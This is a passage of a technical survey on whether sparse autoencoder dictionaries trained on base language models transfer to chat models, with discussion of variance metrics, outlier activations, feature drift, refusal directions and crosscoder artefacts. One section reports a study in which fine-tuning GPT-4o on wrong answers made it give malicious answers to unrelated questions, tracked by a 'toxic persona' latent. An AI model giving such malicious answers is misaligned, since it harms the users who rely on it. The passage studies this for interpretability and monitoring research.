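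In a much smaller pair, Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters, the base model's dictionary explained 59.2% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 76.1% for the chat model's own dictionary, yet it added less loss (0.24 against 0.43). The chat model's dictionary explained only 4.5 points less of the variance in the base model's activations than the base model's own dictionary did. By explained variance, then, the chat dictionary transferred better than the base dictionary, the reverse of the pattern in Mistral.

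A worse reconstruction could raise the loss less if it made the chat model more like the base model. The Qwen chat model predicts The Pile poorly, with a loss of 2.99 compared with the base model's 2.29. Rebuilding its activations from base-model directions may remove some of what post-training added and make it better at predicting documents. If so, a small rise in loss would reflect that change and would not be evidence that the dictionary had captured the chat model's own state. Comparing the chat model's full predictions with and without the SAE would avoid this problem, because any departure from its usual behaviour would count as an error.

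### A few enormous activations

All these figures exclude activations whose length exceeds a threshold. These outliers made up less than 1% of tokens in every model (about 0.2% in Mistral), and most were beginning-of-sequence or newline tokens. In the Mistral chat model, 53% were beginning-of-sequence tokens and 46% were newlines. In the Qwen chat model, 29% were beginning-of-sequence tokens and the rest were all within the first ten positions.

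A dictionary trained on the other model reconstructs these tokens poorly. With the outliers included, the base dictionary's mean squared error on the Mistral chat model rose from 1,327 to 724,350, while the chat dictionary's stayed at 1,054. If 0.2% of the tokens caused the whole increase, the squared error on each was roughly 250,000 times the usual amount. For Qwen, the base dictionary's explained variance on the chat model fell to −160%, which means that returning the mean activation every time would have been more accurate.

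*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* explains how outliers of this kind distort the score. They stretch the activations along one direction, the first principal component or PC1, which holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models tested. If w₁ is that share, the total splits into two parts:

FVU = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_rest

A native dictionary reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The second term is small whenever w₁ is near 1, even if the dictionary reconstructs everything else poorly. For Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

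The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can exaggerate a failure in a transfer test. Suppose the first principal component (PC1) holds 97% of the variance, and a dictionary trained on the same model reconstructs it perfectly but leaves 30% of the remaining variance unexplained. Its FVU is 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.009. If a dictionary trained on another model does just as well on the rest but misses 4% of the variance along PC1, its FVU is 0.97 × 0.04 + 0.009 ≈ 0.048. That is more than five times as high, although the two dictionaries differ only in how well they reconstruct PC1.

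Dropping the first token of each sequence stops PC1 from dominating the variance in only some models. It reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Removing the longest activations is more reliable. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, the FVU outside PC1 is typically about 99 times the total FVU. After the longest 0.8% or so of activations were removed, the two were nearly equal at the early and middle layers tested. In the original Gemma Scope they are nearly equal without any filtering, so its scores need little correction.

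Filtering makes the comparison fairer on ordinary tokens, but it excludes the start of the sequence and some line breaks. Passing the test therefore shows only that the dictionary can reconstruct the chat model's activations at the remaining positions. Anyone who monitors or edits the model at the excluded positions needs a separate test.

### A pair that failed, and a cheap repair

The third pair in the 2024 test was the base and chat versions of the first-generation Gemma with 2 billion parameters. Transfer failed in both directions, even with the outliers removed. The base dictionary raised the chat model's loss by 6.99, compared with 0.06 for the chat model's own dictionary and 9.3 for deleting the activation. When the chat dictionary was applied to the base model, 6,928 latents fired on each token, compared with 39 for the base model's own dictionary, and the loss rose by 96. The researchers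 attribute the failure to an unusually large difference in weights between the two versions.

Further fine-tuning on narrow subjects gave a similar split between the families. In a version of Gemma trained on Python code, activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 with the base model's, and the base dictionary was again useless. In a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics problems, the similarities clustered near 1, and the base dictionary still worked reasonably well. Two pairs are too few to establish a rule, but comparing the activations directly takes minutes and may show whether a dictionary is worth trying.

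For Mistral and Qwen, the researchers repaired the base dictionary by training it further on the chat model's activations. The Mistral repair took 5 million tokens, less than 1% of the 800 million used to train each original dictionary. This time the researchers included the outliers when scoring every dictionary.

| Dictionary, on the Mistral chat model | Variance explained | Active latents per token | Rise in loss |
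|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unchanged | 32.2% | 170 | 0.14 |
| Base, after 5 million more tokens | 65.4% | 86 | 0.11 |
| Chat, from scratch | 69.4% | 101 | 0.08 |

The repaired dictionary falls a little short of the native one on both fidelity scores, though it uses fewer latents. Much of the gain must come from learning to handle the outliers, since the unchanged dictionary already explained 60.9% of the variance when they were excluded. For Qwen, training on 2.5 million tokens raised the explained variance from −160% to 74.2%, close to the native dictionary's 76.2%, and lowered the added loss to slightly below the native dictionary's.

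The repair took only 5 million tokens of training. That is very few for learning a new dictionary of 131,000 latents, so it is evidence that the two models share most of their directions. The researchers did not check whether the repaired dictionary's latents were as easy to interpret as the native one's, and they did not try the repair on Gemma, the pair that needed it most.

McDougall and colleagues later trained the chat dictionaries of Gemma Scope 2 by starting from the base dictionaries. They say that this speeds up training and lets researchers compare base and chat dictionaries directly. However, a chat dictionary trained this way may keep base directions that training from scratch would not have found, so a close resemblance between the two dictionaries is weaker evidence of shared structure than if both had started at random.

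### On the chat model's own answers

The Pile is a poor sample of the question answering that people use chat models for, so the 2024 researchers scored both dictionaries on the Mistral chat model's answers to about 50 instructions, still without the outliers. The chat dictionary explained 54.4% of the variance and increased the loss by 0.30, compared with 49.7% and 0.33 for the base dictionary.

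Both dictionaries did worse on the answers than on The Pile, and the gap between them narrowed from 8.3 points to 4.7. Moving from documents to answers lowered the chat dictionary's score by 14.8 points, a larger drop than the change of weights had caused. Fifty instructions are a small sample, but the drop is large enough that a dictionary shouldn't be called native unless it was trained on the right text as well as the right model.

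Lieberum and colleagues ran a larger version of the test on Gemma 2 9B, a successor to the Gemma model that had failed it. They sampled 1,024 answers from the chat model and compared base dictionaries with chat dictionaries at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42. The base dictionaries raised the loss by almost as little as the chat dictionaries did. They lagged further behind in FVU, so the two scores disagreed as they had in Mistral.

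The chat dictionaries were trained on pretraining documents placed between the markers of the chat template, so neither they nor the base dictionaries had learned from real answers. This makes for a clean comparison of the two models' weights, but dictionaries trained on actual conversations might have beaten the base ones by more.

A difference in vector length does not seem to explain the gap. Rescaling the chat activations to the average length of the base ones reduced the number of active latents but very slightly worsened the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. Lieberum and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features fire, and adds some chat-specific features with little influence on the next token. If the base dictionary missed those features, the FVU would rise and the loss would barely change. The transfer scores are consistent with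 this account but cannot confirm it, because they do not show which directions the dictionary missed.

Inserting a base dictionary sometimes lowered the chat model's loss on users' prompts. Lieberum and colleagues explain that post-training teaches a model to write answers but does not train it to predict what users type. The same thing happened with Qwen in the 2024 test, where the base dictionary lowered the loss on prompts by 0.51 and the native one raised it by 2.35. Loss is therefore a poor measure of transfer on user prompts, and explained variance is a better one.

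### Checks without a native dictionary

Several later checks test one base-model dictionary on both models, without training a second dictionary for the chat model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, did this for Gemma 2 2B with 409,000 tokens of web text. The dictionary added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. The paper concludes that the dictionary transfers, and it does work about as well in the chat model as in the base model. But it damages both heavily, since a rise of 0.86 in loss multiplies the probability of the correct token by only 0.42.

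*Llama Scope* (2024) tested a dictionary trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B in both the base and chat models. At equal sparsity, its reconstructions increased loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. The two models were handling different tasks, and *Llama Scope* warns that the increase may be smaller in the chat model simply because the chat tasks are less sensitive to reconstruction errors. Without a dictionary trained on the chat model and scored on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the 0.090 a better-matched dictionary could have removed.

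Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, applied base-model dictionaries to an instruction-tuned diffusion language model, a type of model that starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over several steps. They concluded that the features remain stable through post-training. Their explained variance is not comparable with the other figures here, because they divide the error by the average squared length of the activations instead of their variance. For example, if activations had mean 3 and standard deviation 1, a dictionary that always returned the mean would score 90% by their formula and 0% by the usual one.

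### How far current work relies on transfer

Many researchers now treat it as settled that dictionaries transfer between base and chat models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, uses a dictionary of 2.1 million latents to study post-trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The dictionary was trained on the base model's middle-layer activations on pretraining documents, and the study then applied it to chat conversations. This changes the weights, the text and the format together, whereas the main Mistral test changed only the weights.

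*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies Gemma Scope's base-model dictionaries to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at all 42 layers, citing the 2024 test and the one in the Gemma Scope paper. Lieberum and colleagues had dictionaries trained on the chat model for comparison at only three of those layers, the deepest being layer 31. In OLMo 2 32B, supervised fine-tuning changed the activations most near the final layer. If Gemma 2 behaves similarly, the untested layers include those where transfer is most likely to fail.

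A measurement on a newer model supports this worry. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied a base dictionary from Qwen-Scope to the chat version of Qwen3 1.7B, at the last of its 28 layers. Over 549 items, the dictionary explained 50% of the variance, and its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the real activations. The paper calls the transfer marginal. An earlier check had given higher scores, 82% and 0.90, even though it used activations from the wrong layer, four below the intended one. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary matches its input.

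Even so, an intervention based on the dictionary's features flipped the outcome in all 30 cases tried, and the paper gives this more weight than the reconstruction score. The two results are compatible, since a dictionary may miss half of an activation's variance and still contain the few directions an experiment needs. But success with those directions does not show that the dictionary is a reliable test of whether a whole activation is natural, because the missing half could contain anything.

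It is also unclear how much of the missing half is due to post-training, because the last layer may be hard to reconstruct in the base model as well. Only a native chat dictionary scored on the same items would separate the two causes. Qwen-Scope does not include one, since it covers six Qwen models only in their base versions and a seventh, Qwen3.5 27B, only in its chat version. If the Mistral repair also works on these models, a few million tokens of further training would be enough to produce the chat dictionary.

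## Do dictionaries transfer because the activations stay alike, or because old features fire in new places?

A base model's dictionary could reconstruct chat activations for two reasons. The first is that post-training may barely move the activations. If the two models' activations on a token are close, a dictionary that fits one will also fit the other. The 2024 report on the transfer test favoured this explanation.

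The alternative is feature drift, a change in when and how strongly existing features fire. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning recombines concepts the base model already has. The activations may then move far, but along old directions, so the old dictionary still contains the features needed to reconstruct them.

The two explanations can be tested on tokens where the paired activations are far apart. If similarity explains transfer, the dictionary should fail on those tokens, but if drift does, it should succeed there with a different set of latents. Similarity would make the base model a fair stand-in for the chat model when judging naturalness, whereas drift would mean that the chat model often combines features in ways the base model rarely does.

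### Six models at three depths

Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries for six base models: Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion). In each model they chose layers at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the depth. The dictionaries are TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents on each token, here 100 of 65,536. They trained each one on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a large pretraining corpus.

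The researchers then changed the text first and the weights second, scoring each dictionary on the base model reading SlimPajama, the base model reading conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M (a public collection of chats with language models), and the chat model reading the same conversations. Moving to chat text raised the FVU by about 5 percentage points, roughly twice the 2 to 3 points added by moving to the chat model's weights. Dictionaries trained on the chat models and chat text did about 9 points better than the transferred ones, despite training on only a quarter as many tokens.

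Qwen2.5 was an exception: its FVU hardly changed in any setting. Galichin and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data already contained many conversations. Activations with very large norms might also explain it. The scores excluded only the tokens that start and end a sequence, so a single direction may still have dominated the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that one direction accounts for 99.7% of the variance in Qwen 2.5 7B. At that share, a 10-point rise in FVU outside that direction would add only 0.03 points to the total. The share varies with the layer and the text, so this explanation is only a possibility. Scoring Qwen2.5 again without its largest activations would test it.

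### Tokens on which the two models differ

To test the similarity explanation, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on 10 million tokens of SlimPajama and measured the share of tokens whose paired activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share across the six models was 13.0% in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late layers.

Cosine similarity may understate the change, because it stays high when activations share a large constant component. Suppose two activations share a component of length 3 and each has a remainder of length 1. Even if the remainders are at right angles to each other, the cosine is 9/10, so the pair would just pass as similar although everything specific to the token had changed.

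The overall FVU can be good even if the base dictionaries handle the divergent tokens poorly, so it doesn't establish Galichin and colleagues' claim that the dictionaries must handle those tokens well. Suppose a dictionary leaves 15% of the variance unexplained on the 85% of tokens that are similar, and 30% on the rest. If the variance is the same in both groups, the overall figure is 17.25%, which is 2.25 points above 15%. That is about the size of the rise they measured when they changed the weights, so similarity on most tokens could account for the average score by itself.

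Their explained ratio is a better test, because they calculate it on the divergent tokens alone:

ER = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

The ratio is the dictionary's squared error on the chat activations divided by the squared distance between the two models' activations, with both averaged over tokens. A dictionary that reconstructed every chat activation as its base counterpart would score 1. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and depths, so the dictionaries capture part of what distinguishes the chat activations from the base ones.

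The test is lenient, though, because the same ratio allows a larger error when the two activations are further apart. If two activations of length 1 have a cosine of 0.8, their squared distance is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so a ratio of 0.5 leaves an error of 0.2, a fifth of the activation's squared length. Galichin and colleagues also don't report the dictionary's error on the base activations for these tokens, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from post-training and how much the dictionary would have made anyway.

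The intersection ratio then tests whether different latents are active:

IR = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|

F_base and F_chat are the sets of latents that fire on the same token in the base and chat models. The number of latents in both sets, divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each set has exactly 100 latents, so s shared latents give a ratio of s / (200 − s), and the reported range corresponds to between 18 and 67 shared latents. Two random sets of 100 would share 0.15 latents on average, so many latents carry over from base to chat. Still, between a third and four fifths of the active latents change. Galichin and colleagues take this as confirmation of drift.

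### How many latents would change anyway?

A latent fires only if its score passes a cutoff, so a small change in the activation can switch it on or off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes how, when someone rephrases a text, latents just below the cutoff in a TopK dictionary can displace latents that were active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that a dictionary with a fixed number of active latents cannot add a new one without dropping another. Low overlap between active latents is therefore evidence of drift only if it is lower than this switching would produce.

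Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the overlap without changing the models' weights. They edited 1,000 short prompts in several ways and used 27 published dictionaries for eight models to compare the latents active at the same word before and after each edit. Their overlap measure has the same formula as the intersection ratio.

| Edit to the prompt | Example | Average overlap |
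|---|---|---|
| Swapping a word | "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.78 |
| Changing punctuation | An added comma | 0.69 |
| Adding an instruction about the request | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | A remark about an office window | 0.38 |
| Adding a format wrapper | "Prompt:" before the text | 0.38 |
| Adding a distracting task | A note about bicycles to ignore | 0.36 |

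Galichin and colleagues report overlaps of 0.1 to 0.5 between base and chat models. These are lower than the overlaps after small edits to the wording, so trivial fluctuations in which features fire are unlikely to explain the whole result. But even a wrapper as short as the word "Prompt:" reduced the overlap to 0.38, well inside that range. On the tokens where the two models differ most, post-training may change the active features about as much as a short preface does.

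The comparison is rough, because Mei and Ma used no TopK dictionaries and did not select tokens by how far the activations had moved. Galichin and colleagues kept only pairs with a low cosine, which favours a low overlap. A fairer baseline would pair the base model's own activations for the same token in two different contexts and apply the same cutoff of 0.9. If their overlap were also 0.1 to 0.5, the low ratio would result from the distance between activations, whatever caused that distance.

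Bolik and colleagues also found high turnover of latents in models that had not changed. When they put one to five adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically 20% to 60% of the noun's latents switched off. If as many new ones switched on, the overlaps would be between 0.67 and 0.25. Among the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had scores near zero at the noun and few had strongly negative scores, so most had slipped below their cutoffs with no sign of active suppression.

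A change in weights can have a similarly large effect on latents even when the activations barely change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained the chat version of Gemma 3 1B further on single tasks, keeping a dictionary for the original model fixed. When the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, the average cosine between the original and new activations at layer 22 was 0.971 after 400 examples and 0.960 after 2,000. The cosine between the original and new latent strengths fell from 0.740 to 0.557 over the same period.

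Chopra interprets the fall as a real change in the representation that raw cosine conceals. That is plausible because the dictionary subtracts a constant vector before encoding an activation, which can remove a large shared part like the one in the example above. But the cutoffs could also exaggerate a small change. The experiment does not separate these causes because it has no control in which the weights change without the model learning anything. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, would be one such control. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) quantises a model's weights while keeping the dictionary fixed. If quantisation moved the activations as far as post-training does but switched fewer latents on or off, the case for drift would be stronger.

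Whether the same latents change repeatedly is more informative than how many change. Mei and Ma looked for latents whose strength moved in the same direction under at least four of five variations of an edit. On held-out variations, these latents moved in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for randomly chosen latents from the same pool. Much of what looks like flicker after a preface is therefore systematic. The same procedure would suit paired base and chat models. If the latents have drifted, particular ones should rise or fall consistently across many texts, whereas with flicker a different set would change each time.

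There is some evidence of this kind for further fine-tuning. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) trained the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B on a set of mathematical reasoning problems and measured how far each latent shifted at layer 25. The training mainly affected a small subset of latents. Random changes would have been spread across more of them. The paper links this subset to specific abilities by setting the most-shifted latents to zero and testing the model's mathematics. Because training started from a chat model, the result doesn't show that the much larger change from base to chat is equally concentrated.

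### What the refusal direction shows about representation

Galichin and colleagues also applied their dictionary to the refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour that post-training adds. They computed the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, at the last token of the chat template. They then tested how well a few latents from the base dictionary could reconstruct this direction.

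They selected one set of latents whose strength rose most from harmless to harmful instructions in the chat model, and a second set by applying the same rule to the base model, which read the instructions without the template. They then combined the latents in each set, using non-negative weights chosen to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible.

| Latents used | Cosine, selected in the chat model | Cosine, selected in the base model |
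|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 latents appeared in both sets of 64. Galichin and colleagues conclude that existing features have a new use in the chat model. The dictionary was trained only on base activations, so these latents cannot have originated in the chat model, which supports that conclusion. A cosine of 0.51 is also much higher than chance, since 64 random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space would typically reach no more than √(64/2304) ≈ 0.17.

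But a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 0.51² ≈ 26% of the direction's squared length. The other 74% could consist of more old features, each contributing a little, or of directions that the base model never used. Adding latents until the fit is perfect would not show which, because the dictionary has far more directions than the space has dimensions. A combination of enough latents could probably match almost any vector, including one the base model never used.

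The advantage of the chat-selected latents is also partly built into the method. A decoder is linear, so the dictionary's own version of the refusal direction is

r̂ = W_dec (z̄_harmful − z̄_harmless)

where z̄ is the average strength of every latent on one set of instructions. Choosing the latents with the largest differences in the chat model amounts to keeping the largest positive terms of this sum. They should fit the chat model's direction better than latents chosen from another model, and a fairer comparison would match the base selection with the base model's own difference between harmful and harmless instructions. The two selections differ in format too, since only the chat model's prompts had the template.

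*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on the base model reconstructed a Gemma chat model's refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86. After further training of the dictionary on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the cosine rose to 0.98. The share of the direction's squared length that the dictionary missed fell from 26% to 4%. The base dictionary could therefore already represent most of the direction, which supports the view that the chat model reuses base-model features. The part recovered only after the further training might be new to the chat model, or it might be something the base model can also represent but seldom does so on pretraining text. Running the base model on the same conversations would help distinguish these possibilities.

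### Persona and backtracking features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* gives a clearer example of an old feature firing in a new place. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the chat version of GPT-4o on wrong answers in a narrow field, such as car maintenance, and found that it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They took a dictionary trained on GPT-4o's base model and ranked its latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the model with the top 1,000 to find which affected its behaviour.

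The most influential latent is labeled "toxic persona". In pretraining documents, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In the malicious models, it fired more strongly while they answered ordinary test questions, and the size of the increase separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the comparison. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model had given any answer that counted as misaligned.

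Here the latent's meaning in the base model helps to explain the chat model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence of reuse than a change in overlap. However, the comparison is between a chat model and a further fine-tuned version of it. OpenAI's researchers note that their fine-tuning was brief, so they expected the representations to stay similar, and that longer post-training might require crosscoders. More generally, a dictionary trained on the base model can describe a change only using the latents it already has, so it will find reused features whether or not new ones exist. Crosscoders, which are trained on both models, do find latents specific to the chat model.

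Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking without using dictionaries. A reasoning model backtracks when it drops a line of thought and tries another, often with the word "Wait". Their reasoning model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They ran this model and the base model on the same reasoning texts and recorded layer-10 activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before each instance of backtracking. They then subtracted the average activation over the texts to get one backtracking vector for each model.

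Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model's activations induced backtracking about as well as adding the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model's vector probably represents something more abstract than words like "Wait", because it did not simply raise their probability. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so they share roughly 55% of their squared length.

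In this case the direction was already present when the base model processed the texts, so the feature did not need to fire in new places. The direction's effect on later layers changed. This is reuse, but not drift in the strict sense. It also separates two meanings of "natural", because a state can be typical of the base model and still trigger computation in the reasoning model that the base model never performs.

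Ward and colleagues present the result as an existence proof. They examined only one reasoning model. The direction was present in many contexts where no backtracking followed, and some backtracking occurred without it. Random noise also made "Wait" somewhat more frequent, though the vector had a much larger effect.

### A good reconstruction can still be atypical

Even if drift fully explains transfer, it does not make chat activations typical of the base model. For example, two features might each fire on one token in 1,000 in the base model, independently of each other, so they fire together on one token in a million. In the chat model, each might fire on one token in 100, and when one fires, the other also fires half the time, so they fire together on one token in 200.

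Suppose the directions of features A and B do not interfere. When both fire, the decoder adds their directions, and the sum is equally accurate in either model. The reconstruction error does not depend on how often the pair occurs, yet the pair is 5,000 times as common in the chat model. Counting the features one at a time would miss most of this difference, since each alone is only 10 times as common.

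The same applies to the strength at which a latent fires. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the average state at a template token was 6, six standard deviations from the base mean. The base model almost never enters such a state, but a dictionary with a latent along that direction could still reconstruct it exactly by firing the latent at a strength of 6, because above the cutoff a latent's contribution grows with its strength.

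A low FVU is therefore evidence about which directions a model uses, but typicality depends on how often and how strongly the model uses them together. If Galichin and colleagues are right, post-training changes these frequencies and strengths. A monitor based on a base dictionary's reconstruction error would pass the pair of A and B in either model, but one based on how often the base model produces the pair would raise an alarm on one in every 200 tokens of ordinary chat.

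## What do crosscoders find that only the chat model has?

A base-model dictionary has no latents for directions that post-training may have added, so finding them requires a method that learns from both models. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that takes the base and chat activations for the same token and reconstructs both from one shared set of latents.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, introduced crosscoders. Some latents had a direction in the fine-tuned model but almost none in the base model, and these looked like concepts that fine-tuning had added. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested this interpretation on Gemma 2 2B. It found that most such latents were by-products of the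 original training penalty, and that a different training method avoids most of the problem.

### One firing strength, two directions

Let h_base and h_chat be the two models' activations for one token. The encoder gives each latent j a single firing strength:

f_j = max(0, e_j^base · h_base + e_j^chat · h_chat + b_j)

The vectors e_j^base and e_j^chat set how strongly the latent responds to each model's activation, and b_j is a constant. Two decoders then use the same strengths with different directions:

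ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j^base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j^chat + c_chat

If both models represent a concept in the same way, the latent's two directions should be similar. If only the chat model represents it, the base direction doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations, so training should shrink its length towards zero.

The original training method minimises

L = ½E_base + ½E_chat + μ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

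where E_base and E_chat are the reconstruction errors and μ sets the weight of the penalty. This is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the firing strengths. It includes the lengths of the directions because the network could otherwise avoid it by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

To sort the latents, Lindsey and colleagues compare the lengths of the two directions. The relative norm difference is

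Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖)]

The score is 0 if the chat direction has no length, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 1 if the base direction has no length. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if it scores from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. A chat-only latent can still contribute something to the base reconstruction, because at a score of 0.9 its base direction is a fifth as long as its chat direction.

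### A penalty that erases weak features

The L1 penalty can cause complete shrinkage, an artefact in which it removes a concept's base direction even though the base model contains the concept. This happens when the concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model.

Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the chat activation and 1 in the base activation. Let c be the latent's contribution to a reconstruction, and let μ = 1. If the reconstruction loss is half the squared error, the total loss for a model in which the concept has strength s is ½(s − c)² + c.

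| Contribution c | Cost for the chat model (s = 3) | Cost for the base model (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |

The contribution that minimizes the loss is 2 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. In general it is s − μ, where s is the concept's strength, or zero if s is below μ. The latent therefore has no base direction and a norm difference of 1, even though the base activation contains a third as much of the concept as the chat activation.

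### One concept stored as two latents

The other artefact, latent decoupling, can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent the concept with the same unit-length direction, always at strength 1. The concept is present in both models on 10 tokens, in only the chat model on 4 others, and in only the base model on another 3.

An informative dictionary would use three latents: a shared one for the 10 tokens the models have in common, a chat-only one for the chat model's other 4 and a base-only one for the base model's other 3. But two latents can reconstruct everything just as well, if a chat-only latent fires on all 14 of the chat model's tokens and a base-only latent fires on all 13 of the base model's. Both dictionaries have a penalty of 27, which is 10 × 2 + 4 + 3 for the three latents and 14 + 13 for the two.

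The loss therefore does not favor the informative version, and the other version leaves a dictionary entry free for something else. The chat-only latent in that other version looks like a concept the base model lacks, but the base model contains the concept on 10 of the 14 tokens where the latent fires.

Both artefacts depend on the penalty adding the two lengths together. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two activations joined end to end would penalise the length of the joined direction, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). A shared latent with two directions of length 1 would then incur a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41 each time it fired, compared with 2 for a pair of one-sided latents, so splitting the concept would increase the penalty. The penalty's push to shrink a short direction would also fade as its length approached zero. Adding the lengths makes one-sided latents more likely, which helps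 in finding differences between the models but also produces one-sided latents where the models don't differ.

### Looking for the concept in the base model

Minder and colleagues' check, latent scaling, asks how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base activations when the latent fires. It finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits a set of target vectors y_i, one per token. The squared error to minimise is

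Σ_i ‖β f_i d − y_i‖² = β² ‖d‖² Σ_i f_i² − 2β Σ_i f_i (d · y_i) + constant

where d is the chat direction and f_i is the firing strength on token i. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ_i f_i (d · y_i) / (‖d‖² Σ_i f_i²)

If the latent always fires at strength 1 and its direction has length 1, β is the average amount of the concept in the targets, over the tokens where the latent fires. The researchers compute β once with the base activations as targets and once with the chat activations, then take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the concept on those tokens, and a ratio near 1 means it has about as much of the concept as the chat model. β_base alone would be harder to interpret, because other features can point partly in the same direction and raise β_base above zero.

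To tell the two artefacts apart, the researchers repeat the calculation with different targets. In complete shrinkage, the crosscoder fails to reconstruct the concept in the base model, so the concept remains in the error. The error ratio uses what is left of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. In latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the concept, so it appears in the base reconstruction. The reconstruction ratio therefore uses the two reconstructions as targets. The invented examples above give these values:

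| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage (strength 3 in chat, 1 in base) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling (present in base on 10 of 14 tokens) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Concept absent from the base activations | 0 | 0 |

A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both examples of artefacts fail this test. Other cutoffs could have been chosen, and these allow some of the concept to be present in the base model. The ratios also can't distinguish a concept that the base model always has at 30% strength from one that it has at full strength 30% of the time.

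### Most chat-only latents were artefacts

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, layer 13, using web pages and conversations. Of its 73,728 latents, 3,176 were chat-only, 1,437 base-only and 53,569 shared. But 2,132 of the chat-only latents, or 67%, had a ratio above 0.6, the level above which the researchers consider the chat-only label false. The test for chat-specific latents is stricter, so even more would fail it. Shrinkage also occurred, with error ratios as high as about 0.5.

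Comparing the directions of chat-only and base-only latents gives direct evidence of decoupling. In 109 pairs, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs often fired strongly on the same tokens, as in the example of one concept stored twice. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never fired strongly together. In those cases the two models seem to use the same direction on different texts, which resembles feature drift.

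The artefacts also appeared in another training run. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a smaller crosscoder with 16,384 latents at the same point in the same models. Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to its 265 chat-only latents and found even higher error ratios, so many of these latents probably suffered from shrinkage. Some still looked different from the shared latents.

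Kissane and colleagues marked the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant", because Gemma's official template often breaks the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest that these plain labels may be one reason the replication found fewer chat-only latents. Choosing the text for any paired comparison is difficult because both models have to read the same tokens, and the chat model's usual template is unfamiliar to the base model.

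### Counting latents instead of penalising their lengths

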